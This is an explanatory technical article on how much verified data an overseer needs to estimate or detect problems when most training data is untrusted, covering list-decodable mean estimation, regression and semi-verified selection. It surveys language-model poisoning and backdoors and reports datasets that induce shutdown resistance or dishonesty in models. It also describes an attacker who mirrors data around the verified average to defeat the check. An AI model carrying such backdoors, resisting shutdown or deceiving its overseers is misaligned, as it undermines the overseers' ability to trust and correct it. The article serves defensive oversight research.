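# How much verified data oversight needs when most training data cannot be trusted

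## The problem: a little checked data and a lot that cannot be trusted

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and the people responsible for a system have usually read almost none of them. A language model first trains on a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller collection of prompts paired with the responses it should give. Mistakes or deliberately planted material in either collection can affect the model's behaviour. An overseer, meaning whoever has to vouch for the finished model, can pay people to check some of the examples but rarely all of them.

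The overseer therefore holds two collections. The *verified set* is small, and someone has checked and vouches for every example in it. (Papers also call it trusted, clean or reference data.) The *untrusted data* is the large remainder, which may contain honest, mistaken and deliberately planted examples, with nothing to mark which is which. The *clean share*, or α, is the fraction of the untrusted data that comes from the honest source. How large must the verified set be, and how closely must it resemble the honest data, for the overseer to use the untrusted data or detect what is wrong with it?

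### Where untrusted data comes from

The web is the largest source of text for language models, and it is getting harder to tell who or what wrote that text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Machine-written text isn't necessarily wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the web can be trusted. But anyone who trains a model on web text is training it partly on the output of unknown models.

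Outsiders can also plant text in training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two attacks that guarantee malicious examples will appear in datasets too large to curate by hand, though its authors knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. In January 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will pick it up. It is unclear how many owners will join.

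Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, are another source of unreliable data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. So most of the workers in an ordinary study can be unreliable even when there is no attacker. Workers also hand their tasks to language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen this happen. The true number is probably higher, because there is no reliable way to detect it yet.

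Outside contributors also publish datasets and trained models for others to build on. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security analysis, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned versions of either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Developers rely heavily on such material. Amazon's open training recipe, documented in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses 9.01 million fine-tuning examples from 17 public datasets and no new human annotation. Other language models wrote many of the responses. The team screened the collection, mainly for leaked test questions, and removed 4,187 examples.

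### Poisoned examples, backdoors and triggers

Much bad data results from carelessness, but a *poisoned example* is planted by somebody to change what the model does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning attacks broadly, as attacks during the training stage, and separates them by aim. Some degrade the whole model, which ordinary performance tests usually reveal.

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. It is harder to notice because the model looks normal the rest of the time. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. In text, the trigger can be a character, a word or a sentence.

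Few real-world poisoning attacks have been documented, and most were crude. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and a campaign against Gmail's spam filter that used millions of emails. Poisoning a language model may take far fewer examples, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number needed stays roughly the same however large the training set is.

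### A running case

Take an overseer with one million fine-tuning examples, a clean share of perhaps one tenth, and five minutes to verify one example.

A million examples is modest next to the nine million in Amazon's recipe. Five minutes per example is realistic for self-contained questions, since validators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level search questions, averaged four minutes. But it is too low for long or technical examples. Verification for *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark on translating data-science code, took 15 minutes for a small task and an hour for a whole project.

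The clean share of one tenth is a pessimistic assumption. By comparison, the pronoun study kept 18 of its 41 workers, or 44%. A low guess is safe because a method that works when a tenth of the data is honest, whatever the rest contains, also works when half is honest.

Checking all one million examples would take about 83,000 hours, or about forty years of one person's full-time work. Checking a thousand would take 83 hours, about two working weeks. At the $24 an hour that *ORCA*'s annotators earned, checking the full million would cost $2 million. A large AI company could pay that, but it would find it harder to pay for checking nine million examples that take an hour each.

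Each check takes five minutes and may end in a rejection. If the overseer draws candidates at random from the million, about nine in ten will fail, so finding each honest example takes roughly fifty minutes. A verified example takes about five minutes only when the candidates come from a source that is already mostly honest, such as the overseer's own staff.

### Why a bad majority defeats every method

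*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that if α, the fraction of honest data, is above one half, an algorithm can estimate the honest data's average without any verified examples. The error is proportional to the spread of the honest data, whatever the other points look like. This guarantee fails when α is one half, because of a symmetry between the honest data and the rest.

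Suppose each response has a quality score, and the honest scores cluster around 3. An attacker copies the whole honest distribution, shifts it up by 4, and contributes exactly as many points. The overseer sees two clumps of the same size and shape, one around 3 and one around 7. The data would look the same if the honest scores clustered around 7 and the attacker had shifted the copy down by 4, so any method must give the same answer in both cases. An answer of 3 is right in one case and off by 4 in the other, and an answer of 5 is off by 2 in both. In general, if the attacker shifts the copy by a distance v, every method is off by at least v/2 in one of the two cases. The attacker picks v, so the error has no upper limit. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only shows the same two clumps more precisely.

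The running case is worse because only one tenth of the data is clean. An attacker can add nine shifted copies of the 100,000 clean examples, and a method that picks one of the ten groups is right one time in ten. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) state the general rule that estimation is impossible if every data point has at least a one-half chance of being corrupt.

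This is a worst case, and careless workers don't coordinate. If their errors scatter widely, the honest clump may still stand out. But it would be unwise to count on that, because bad data can clump without any attacker. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen crowd workers use language models, about a third had noticed it because different workers gave such similar answers.

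Breaking the tie requires information from outside the untrusted data, but perhaps not much. If the untrusted data narrow the possibilities to a short list of candidate answers (an approach called *list-decodable learning*) and the clumps are tight, a single verified score of 3.2 is strong evidence for the clump at 3 over the clump at 7.

### The semi-verified model

Charikar and colleagues formalized this idea as the *semi-verified model*. A learner observes n data points. An unknown subset of αn points are real draws from a distribution p\*, the honest source, and the remaining (1 − α)n are arbitrary. The learner also observes k verified points that are certain to come from p\*. The goal is to recover some property of p\*, such as its average, and the question is how small k can be. In the running case, n is 1,000,000, αn is 100,000, and k is the number of verified points the overseer has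 to obtain.

"Unknown" means that the learner does not know which points are real. "Arbitrary" means that the other points can be bad in any way, whether from sloppy work, systematic bias, or an attacker who has seen the honest points and designs the fake ones around them. A guarantee in this model therefore does not depend on any assumption about how the data went bad.

That generality requires a demanding assumption about the verified points. They have to be draws from p\*, which makes them representative of the honest data as well as correct. If the checkers skip long or difficult examples, the verified set doesn't come from p\*, even if every example they approve is correct. In the running case, honest examples that the overseer finds by random draws from the million are representative if the checkers judge correctly, but they take fifty minutes each. Examples from the overseer's staff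 take five minutes each, but may differ from the honest part of the million in ways nobody has measured.

### The baseline that untrusted data must beat

The overseer could also discard the million examples and use only the verified set. The untrusted data are useful only if they reduce the number of verified points the overseer needs.

Say the overseer wants to know how honest responses score on average on d separate qualities, such as politeness, length or willingness to refuse. The number d is the *dimension*. Rescale each quality so that its variance among honest responses is 1, and call the true vector of averages μ. The *error tolerance* ε is the largest acceptable distance between the estimate and μ, counting all d qualities together. The natural estimate is x̄, the average of the k verified points. Averaging k independent draws divides the variance of each quality by k, and the expected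 squared distance adds up these variances:

E‖x̄ − μ‖² = 1/k + 1/k + … + 1/k (d terms) = d/k

d/k = ε² gives k = d/ε²

This is the standard rate from classical statistics, and Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same d/n term for error without corruption. For one quality and a tolerance of 0.1 (a tenth of a standard deviation), the overseer needs 100 verified points, which take a little over eight hours to check at five minutes each. For 100 qualities at the same tolerance, the overseer needs 10,000 points, which take 833 hours at five minutes each and ten times that at fifty. Loosening the tolerance to 0.5 reduces the 10,000 points to 400 points.

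The formula concerns the average squared error, but a guarantee also needs a *failure probability* δ, which limits how often the method may miss its tolerance. Taking k = d/(δε²) is always enough, and for bell-shaped data a small δ requires far fewer extra points than this. The formula also concerns the combined error across all d qualities. If an overseer only needs each of the 100 averages to be within 0.1 separately, about 1,700 points are enough for bell-shaped data with δ at 5%. The stricter limit on combined error makes sense when a later step uses all the qualities together, because many small errors then add up.

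The factor of d is the main difficulty, and untrusted data can help reduce it. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) note in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that semi-verified methods can give useful estimates with far fewer verified points than dimensions.

### Why one count does not cover all three tasks

So far the task has been to recover an answer, and some undetected bad data is tolerable there because a planted example that barely moves the estimate does hardly any harm. The number of verified points needed depends on the dimension, the tolerance and the share of the data that is clean.

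Finding poisoned examples is a different job. A hundred planted examples in a million may install a backdoor while leaving every average almost unchanged, so a good estimate of the honest data is no evidence that they are absent. Detection methods are instead judged by their *detection rate*, the share of bad items they flag, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of good items they flag by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overseer in the running case would lose 1,000 of the 100,000 honest examples. Researchers often combine the two rates into one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad item above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For this job, the verified set has to show what normal examples look like, including the rare but honest ones that a detector would otherwise flag.

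Even after a perfect check of every example, the third task would remain, which is noticing when the trained model behaves abnormally. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They produced 6,575, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read the data from 64 datasets correctly predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model did so in 86%. Since the search favoured datasets with surprising effects, people would probably do better than 63% on everyday data. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from outside the laboratory, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned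 out to make the model more dishonest.

Sometimes there may be nothing in the text to find. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed one model to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. How general this effect is remains disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this hidden transmission to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. Ye and colleagues also used LoRA in their search, but many of their datasets worked on other model families and sizes too.

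For this task the overseer instead has to verify cases in which the trained model did what it should and, as far as anyone can tell, for the right reasons. One approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, compares the model's internal processing on a new input with its processing on those verified cases, and flags the output if the two look different. The number of verified cases needed depends on how many false alarms the overseer can tolerate and how varied the model's normal work is.

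## Reducing untrusted data to a short list of possible answers

No method can guarantee a single right answer when most of the data may be bad, but a method can still guarantee a short list that contains a good one. Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is sure to be within ε of the truth. Balcan, Blum and Vempala had already introduced the idea for clustering in 2008, but their lists became far too long in high dimensions.

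Estimating a mean is the simplest case. In the running example, each data point has d coordinates, one for each scored quality, and the overseer wants to estimate the average μ of the honest data.

The intuition behind the method is that bad data can't move the answer far if it resembles the honest data, and an algorithm can separate it if it doesn't. In the earlier example, honest scores on a single quality average 3. If all 900,000 bad scores lie between 2 and 4, the average of the whole million is off by at most 0.9. If they are all 7 instead, they form a separate clump, and the overseer can list both 3 and 7 as possible answers.

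A histogram is enough to see this with one quality, but it is much harder with 100, because small deviations add up and a typical honest point lies about √100 = 10 standard deviations from μ. Checking the points one by one then won't reveal a bad clump centred 3 standard deviations from μ.

The overseer could make a crude list by picking 44 examples at random, which gives a 99% chance that at least one is honest. But with 100 qualities, that example is about 10 standard deviations from μ. Averaging k honest examples would reduce the error to about √(d/k), though a random group of k examples is entirely honest only about once in 10^k tries. Reducing the error to 1 takes k = 100, so the list would need about 10^100 entries. A useful method has to use the shape of the data instead of guessing.

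### Why a short list is enough

*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives a short counting proof that a list of about 1/α answers is enough. The version below uses the numbers from the running case.

We choose a distance u large enough that, in every direction, at least 99% of the honest examples lie within u of μ. (In general, a fraction of up to α/10 may lie farther away.) We call a point x a *candidate* if there is a group of 100,000 examples such that, in every direction, at least 99% of the group lies within u of x. The true average μ is a candidate because the honest examples are such a group. An attacker can create more candidates, but each one needs its own 100,000 examples.

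If two candidates are more than 2u apart, no example can be within u of both, measured along the line that joins them. Any example in both candidates' groups is therefore a misfit in at least one. Each group has at most 1,000 misfits, so the two groups share at most 2,000 examples.

Suppose there were 12 candidates, all more than 2u apart. Their groups would have 1,200,000 members in total, and the 66 pairs of groups could share at most 2,000 examples each. The number of different examples would be at least

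12 × 100,000 − 66 × 2,000 = 1,068,000

which is more than the million that exist. So at most 11 candidates can be that far apart. The 2017 paper uses looser arithmetic and gets fewer than 5/α, or 50 here, but the same counting gives about 1.13/α when α is small.

One can make the list by repeatedly adding a candidate that is more than 2u from every entry already on it, until no such candidate is left. Since μ is a candidate, it must be within 2u of some entry. The list can't be much shorter, because the attack with nine shifted copies requires ten entries.

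The proof shows that a short list exists but doesn't give a feasible way to compute it, because finding the candidates means searching through groups of 100,000 examples out of a million.

### The first efficient algorithm

Charikar and colleagues found a feasible way to do this. Roughly, their algorithm solves the problem as if all the data could be trusted, finds the points responsible for a high loss, reduces their weight and solves it again.

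For a mean, the cost of an answer w on an example x_i is the squared distance ‖w − x_i‖². Ordinary averaging picks the single w with the lowest total cost, and one wild example can drag that w anywhere. The algorithm instead gives every example its own answer w_i, and forces all the answers to lie inside one ellipsoid Y, whose size adds to the cost:

minimize Σ c_i ‖w_i − x_i‖² + λ · tr(Y), with every w_i inside Y

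The weights c_i start at 1, tr(Y) is the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes, and λ sets how heavily the ellipsoid's size counts. A bad example can now affect the honest examples' answers only by stretching the ellipsoid.

The next step looks for examples whose answers have little support from other examples. An honest example should have plenty of others like it, so for each example the algorithm finds the best answer it can make by averaging the answers of at least αn/2 examples, which is 50,000 in the running case. If this shared answer has a much higher loss on the example than the example's own answer, w_i, then few other examples support w_i, and the algorithm reduces the example's weight in proportion to the gap. It then solves the whole problem again with the new weights.

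This process could also take too much weight from the honest examples. Charikar and colleagues proved that, as long as the ellipsoid is too large, the fraction of weight the honest examples lose is at most half the fraction the whole dataset loses. Since the dataset can lose at most all of its weight, the honest examples keep at least half of theirs. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, the algorithm groups the answers w_i into clusters, runs again inside each cluster to sharpen the estimate, and reports one answer per cluster. A planted clump of 100,000 similar examples remains after these steps, but it does no harm because it only adds an entry to the list.

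The final list has on the order of 1/α entries, and the best one is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of μ. σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest data in every direction, and the guarantee assumes nothing else about the shape of their distribution. The method needs at least d/α examples. Its main drawback is speed, since each round solves a large optimization problem with a separate answer for each of the million examples.

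### Looking for directions of excess variance

Later methods are mostly based on *filtering*, which researchers first developed for datasets where only a minority of the points are bad. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes the basic algorithm, which starts by finding the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is about what good data would produce, the plain average is good enough. If it is larger, the points at the extremes of that direction are mostly bad, so the algorithm removes them and repeats the process.

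Removing extreme points fails when most of the data are bad. A point is extreme if it is far from the centre, and if the points form two large clumps, we can't tell which one contains the true centre. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart solved this with the *multifilter*, which can return several overlapping subsets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original data.

Suppose the variance is too large in some direction. If nearly all the points lie in a fairly narrow interval, the few far outside it are almost certainly bad, and the multifilter removes them. Otherwise it picks a cut and makes two subsets. One contains everything to the left of the cut plus a margin to its right, and the other contains everything to the right of the cut plus a margin to its left. Whichever side μ is on, one subset keeps nearly all the honest points. The margin is about 15 standard deviations wide at α = 0.1.

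Repeated splitting could produce a huge number of subsets. To prevent this, the multifilter splits a set only if the squared sizes of the two parts add up to no more than the squared size of the original. The squared sizes of all the subsets therefore never add up to more than n². Only subsets with at least αn/2 points matter, and there can be at most 4/α² of those, or 400 in the running case. A final step drops answers that too few examples support and merges those that lie close together. This leaves about 1/α answers and roughly triples the error.

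The variance test also explains the factor 1/√α. If the honest tenth of a dataset sits at a distance D from the overall average, it adds about 0.1 × D² to the variance in that direction. When D is 3.2 standard deviations, this comes to about 1, which is no more than the ordinary variance of honest data. So a variance test can miss an error of about σ/√α.

Filtering has since become much faster. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) matches the accuracy of Charikar and colleagues' algorithm under the same weak assumption, using a method it describes as "potentially practical". *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) brings the running time close to the time it takes to read the data.

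### How long the list is and how far off the best answer may be

The error depends heavily on what we assume about the honest data. It grows like σ/√α if we assume only that their variance is bounded, but more slowly, like σ√log(1/α), if we assume they are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction).

These rates leave out constant factors, which aren't small. The counting proof gives explicit ones. It needs a distance u such that, in any direction, at most a fraction α/20 of the honest source lies more than u from the mean. This threshold leaves some room for sampling error, and the final error is 2u. With bounded variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives u = σ√(20/α). For Gaussian data, a table of the normal distribution gives u. The table below lists both the rates without constants and the proved errors, in units of σ.

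| Clean share α | Honest examples in a million | Longest list needed | Bounded variance: bare rate | Bounded variance: proved error | Gaussian: bare rate | Gaussian: proved error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 11 | 3.2 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 112 | 10 | 89.4 | 2.1 | 7.0 |

With 100 dimensions, a single verified example lies about 10σ from μ. At α = 0.1, the proved error is smaller than that for Gaussian data but nearly 30σ for data with bounded variance. The bounded-variance error only beats a single verified example above about 800 dimensions. The true errors are probably well below the proved ones, since nobody tuned the constants in the proof. Still, a million untrusted examples may be worth less than one verified example if the dimension is low and the overseer assumes very little.

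No method can do much better, because both rates have matching lower bounds. An example shows why the bound holds for bounded variance. Let each of 100 qualities, independently of the others, score 0 in 80% of examples, +2.24 in 10% and −2.24 in 10%, so that its variance is 1. The honest examples could be exactly those that score +2.24 on quality 1, or exactly those that score +2.24 on quality 2, and so on for each quality. Each of these 100 groups contains about a tenth of the data and has variance at most 1 in every direction, and any two of their averages are about 3.2 apart. A list with fewer than 50 entries must therefore miss at least half of these averages by about 1.6 or more. With more qualities the list would have to be longer still, so no list whose length depends only on α can beat the 1/√α rate.

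For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can beat √log(1/α) by more than a constant factor, once the dimension is large enough. They centred many Gaussians in nearly perpendicular directions, close enough together that each can make up an α share of the same dataset. Bounding the fourth moments as well as the variance is an intermediate assumption, and the best rate under it is α^(−1/4), which is 1.8 at α = 0.1.

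All of these errors are far above the tolerance of 0.1 that the overseer might want. More untrusted data of the same quality won't reduce them, but much longer lists can.

### What a computer can find in reasonable time

Using variance alone can't bring the error below 1/√α, even when the honest data are Gaussian, so an efficient algorithm needs other statistics to do better. Averages of higher powers are more sensitive to a small group of distant points. The honest tenth at distance 3.2 adds only 1 to the variance, but it adds about 10 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a standard bell curve. The 2017 multifilter uses this sensitivity to reach an error of about α^(−1/(2t)) with polynomials of degree t, but its running time grows like (d/α) to a power proportional to t.

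Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that this tradeoff is unavoidable. They studied *statistical query* algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Many standard methods fit this description. The three proved that any such algorithm that achieves an error of α^(−1/k) needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them would take about d^(ck) examples, for some constant c. A method outside this class could still do better.

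It is hard to say how much this matters at α = 0.1. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm that reaches the √log(1/α) rate with a list of order 1/α, using d^(O(log(1/α))) examples. If the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, then in 100 dimensions the algorithm needs about 40,000 examples, which the overseer has. If the constant is 2, it needs 1.6 billion.

### From averages to prediction rules

An overseer often wants to learn a rule, such as how much each quality contributes to an overall rating, instead of an average. In linear regression, an honest example has features x and a label y = β·x plus some noise, and the goal is to recover the weights β.

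*List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear regression when most examples are bad, again with a list of order 1/α. Raghavendra and Yau had a similar result at the same time. For Gaussian features, the running time is d/α raised to a power of order 1/α⁸, so at α = 0.1 the exponent is of order a hundred million.

In principle the problem needs far less data. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proves that about d/α³ examples contain enough information. For 100 features at α = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples if the hidden constant is 1. The paper also proves that statistical query algorithms need resources that grow like d to a power of order 1/√α. But 1/√α is only about 3 here, so known algorithms need far more than the lower bound requires.

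Regression also needs an assumption that averages don't, called *anti-concentration*. Two different rules must not give the same label on too many of the honest examples. Ordinary rating scales violate this assumption. Suppose each response has random scores from 0 to 9 on 100 qualities, and a random overall rating from 0 to 9. For each quality, a tenth of the examples have an overall rating equal to the score on that quality. At α = 0.1, there are therefore 100 equally good rules of the form "the overall rating equals the score on quality 17". Karmalkar and colleagues proved that on data like this no list shorter than d can work, however much time the algorithm has. Their method still works on such data if all the true weights have the same size. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the method to a wider range of feature distributions, but the running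 time is far too long for any real dataset.

A more promising route relies on training examples often coming in batches, such as all the answers from one crowd worker. If each contributor is either honest throughout or unreliable throughout, the examples in a batch can be judged together. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) showed that the exponential amount of computation is then no longer needed, as long as each batch contains at least about 1/α examples. At α = 0.1, that is roughly ten examples per worker, which is realistic.

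In *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) reduced the list from order 1/α² to order 1/α and allowed much smaller batches, but the smaller batches help only when α is tiny. With the hidden constants set to 1, their formula gives a batch size of about 350 examples at α = 0.1, and this size falls below 1/α only when fewer than about one contributor in 5,000 is honest.

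### What this requires of real training data

Someone first has to turn each example into numbers, and none of these methods can detect a problem that doesn't show up in those numbers. The overseer also has to supply α. Too high a guess voids the guarantee, so a low guess is safer, but it makes the list longer and the error larger.

The variance condition is stricter than it looks because it applies in every direction, including every weighted combination of qualities. Raters who like a response tend to score it highly on everything, so the scores are correlated. If each of 100 qualities has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation in the worst direction is 5.5, and all the errors in the table grow by that factor. An overseer could rescale the data to remove the correlations, but only with a good estimate of how honest scores vary together, which can't be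 obtained from the untrusted data. Assuming Gaussian data is an even stronger condition. Scores on a five-point scale, lengths of responses and counts of rare events aren't bell-shaped, so it would be risky to rely on the last two columns of the table.

The honest examples must also be independent draws from one source. Real fine-tuning data mix subjects such as coding, medical questions and small talk, and if these lie far apart, σ has to be large enough to cover the distances between them. The overseer could instead treat each subject as a separate honest source. But with ten equally common subjects, each source makes up only 1% of the million examples, so the list grows from 11 entries to 112.

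In Charikar and colleagues' model, an attacker can add examples but can't remove honest ones. If a filter or a hostile contributor selectively deleted honest examples before the overseer received the data, the model's bounds can worsen by up to another factor of 1/√α, which is 3.2 in the running case.

The most serious limit is on applying these methods to trained models. Charikar and colleagues' theorem for means needs at least as many honest examples as dimensions. That is easy for 100 scores, but a billion dimensions, as in the weights of a small language model, would require ten billion examples at α = 0.1. Their more general theorem also requires a convex cost (one where any local minimum is a global minimum), which neural networks lack. Even for a simple linear classifier, whose cost is convex, they call their bound "essentially vacuous". It allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, or about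 3 at α = 0.1, while a classifier that ignores its input has a total loss of only 0.69.

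## How many verified points it takes to pick the right answer

Once an algorithm has reduced the untrusted data to a list of candidate means, picking the right one with verified points is easier than using them to estimate μ from scratch. The number of verified points needed to pick it grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

### Choosing among candidates

Start with two candidates, a and b, a distance D apart, and suppose that a is the true mean. Assume the honest data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The overseer projects each verified point onto the line through a and b, which turns its d scores into one number. Nearly all of a typical point's distance from μ is at right angles to the line, so the projection removes it. The average of k projected points has a standard deviation of only 1/√k. The overseer picks the candidate closer to this average, which is a mistake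 only if the average has strayed more than D/2 towards b. If Z is a standard normal variable, then

P(wrong choice) = P(Z > D√k/2) ≤ exp(−kD²/8)

With m candidates, the overseer picks the one closest to the average of the verified points. This candidate also wins every pairwise comparison. If every rival is at least D from the true mean, each beats it with probability at most exp(−kD²/8), so the chance that any of them does is at most m times that. Setting this equal to the failure probability δ gives

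k = (8/D²) · log(m/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. Charikar and colleagues state the same result as "order log m" verified points.

In the running case, an attacker with nine shifted copies creates ten groups. If neighbouring groups are 4 apart and δ is 5%, the formula gives 2.6, so three verified points are enough, which take 15 minutes to check at five minutes each. A thousand times as many groups would need only three or four more points. The distance between groups matters much more than their number, since ten groups 0.4 apart would need 265 points.

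*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) likewise puts the number of verified points needed at roughly log(1/α) for the short, low-accuracy lists, which have on the order of 1/α entries. The data need not be Gaussian. If the overseer knows only that the variance is bounded, one extreme verified point can spoil an average, but taking the median of several group averages avoids this problem. The number of verified points k still grows like log(m/δ)/D², with a larger constant.

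Whether the verified points come from the honest source matters more. Suppose the overseer's staff write the verified examples, and these are shifted by 1 from honest examples toward a rival group 4 away. The margin for error falls from 2 to 1, and the number of verified points needed rises from three to 11. If the shift reaches 2, no number of verified points is enough.

The attacker also mustn't see the verified points. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) describes an attacker who knows the average of the verified points and replaces half of the data with mirror images of honest points through that average. The verified average then lies exactly halfway between two identical clumps, so the comparison is a tie. With 10 verified points and 100 qualities, the false clump would be about 6 from the true mean.

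### From verified points back to a list

The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose k verified points are enough to solve some task. An overseer with no verified points can use the random guessing described earlier, drawing groups of k untrusted examples and treating each group as verified. Solving the task with each group gives a list of answers, and with about (1/α)^k groups, the list probably contains a good one.

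If a task needs a list of at least M entries, the number of verified points, k, must therefore be at least about log M / log(1/α). At α = 0.1, a task that needs ten entries takes at least one verified point, and a task that needs a million takes at least six. For the ten shifted groups, the number is between one and three.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

Choosing well can't make the best entry on the list any better than it is. With lists of order 1/α, that entry may still be about √log(1/α) from μ. Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could bring the error down to any ε the overseer wants. They proved that it can for Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, using a list of length

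L = exp(C · log²(1/α)/ε²)

for some constant C. The dimension doesn't appear in this formula. Before their paper, nobody knew whether a list of any length independent of the dimension could do this.

The proof assumes so much untrusted data that it forms a smooth density f(x). A mean μ is *α-consistent* if an α share of the data could be honest points centered on μ, which requires f(x) to be at least α times the Gaussian density around μ at every x. Chen and colleagues build the list greedily, as in the earlier counting proof, but the entries need only be ε apart. The hard part is showing that this process stops.

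Each entry μ_i has a cell, the region closer to μ_i than to any other entry. Let q_i be the share of a Gaussian around μ_i that falls in its own cell. At least a fraction α·q_i of the data lies in each cell, and the cells don't overlap, so the q_i add up to at most 1/α. If the entries are far apart, every q_i is close to 1, which gives the familiar limit of about 1/α entries. But if the entries are close together, most of each Gaussian falls in neighbouring cells, and the q_i could be tiny.

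Chen and colleagues handle this with a second set of probabilities. Let p_i be the chance that μ_i is the entry lying furthest along a random direction, so that the p_i add up to 1. Shift the cell of μ_i so that μ_i is at the origin. It then contains every direction in which μ_i is furthest, plus a margin of width ε/2 around them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that adding such a margin to a small region multiplies its probability by a large factor:

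q_i ≥ p_i · exp(cε√log(1/p_i))

In the simplest case, all l entries have p_i = 1/l. The q_i then add up to at least exp(cε√log l). Since the sum can't exceed 1/α, log l is at most log²(1/α)/(c²ε²), which gives the claimed bound on the length.

The p_i needn't be equal, and the argument would fail if a few entries had almost all the probability. Sudakov's inequality rules this out, because the furthest of many well-separated entries must on average lie quite far along a random direction, and a few dominant entries wouldn't reach that far. Going from the crude list to accuracy ε in one step gives log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶. To get the right exponent, Chen and colleagues instead halve the error repeatedly and bound how much the list grows each time.

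No method can succeed with a much shorter list. Suppose half of the data form a Gaussian around the origin. A second Gaussian, containing a tenth of the data and shifted by 2ε, has a lower density than the first everywhere except in a region far out in the direction of the shift. An attacker can add the points missing from that region for an enormous number of different shifts, because each shift needs so few. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, if the dimension is high enough, Chen and colleagues' bound gives at least 60 trillion possible means, and the list must cover all of them.

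### The number of verified points and the break-even dimension

Candidates on this list can be as close together as ε, so choosing among them takes on the order of log L/ε² verified points. Substituting the length of the list gives Chen and colleagues' corollary:

k ≈ log²(1/α)/ε⁴

An overseer who ignores the untrusted data needs d/ε² verified points. Picking an answer from the list takes fewer only if d is greater than log²(1/α)/ε², the break-even dimension. The table gives both counts for α = 0.1, with all hidden constants set to 1.

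| Error tolerance ε | Entries on the list | Verified points with the list | Break-even dimension | Verified points alone, 100 qualities | Verified points alone, 1,000 qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 billion | 85 | 21 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 10³⁷ | 1,400 | 85 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 10²³⁰ | 53,000 | 530 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At a tolerance of 1, five verified points can replace 100 or even 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.1, an overseer with 100 qualities is better off ignoring the untrusted data. Checking 53,000 examples at five minutes each would take 4,400 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If the overseer had to find those examples by drawing at random from the million, they would have to check about 530,000.

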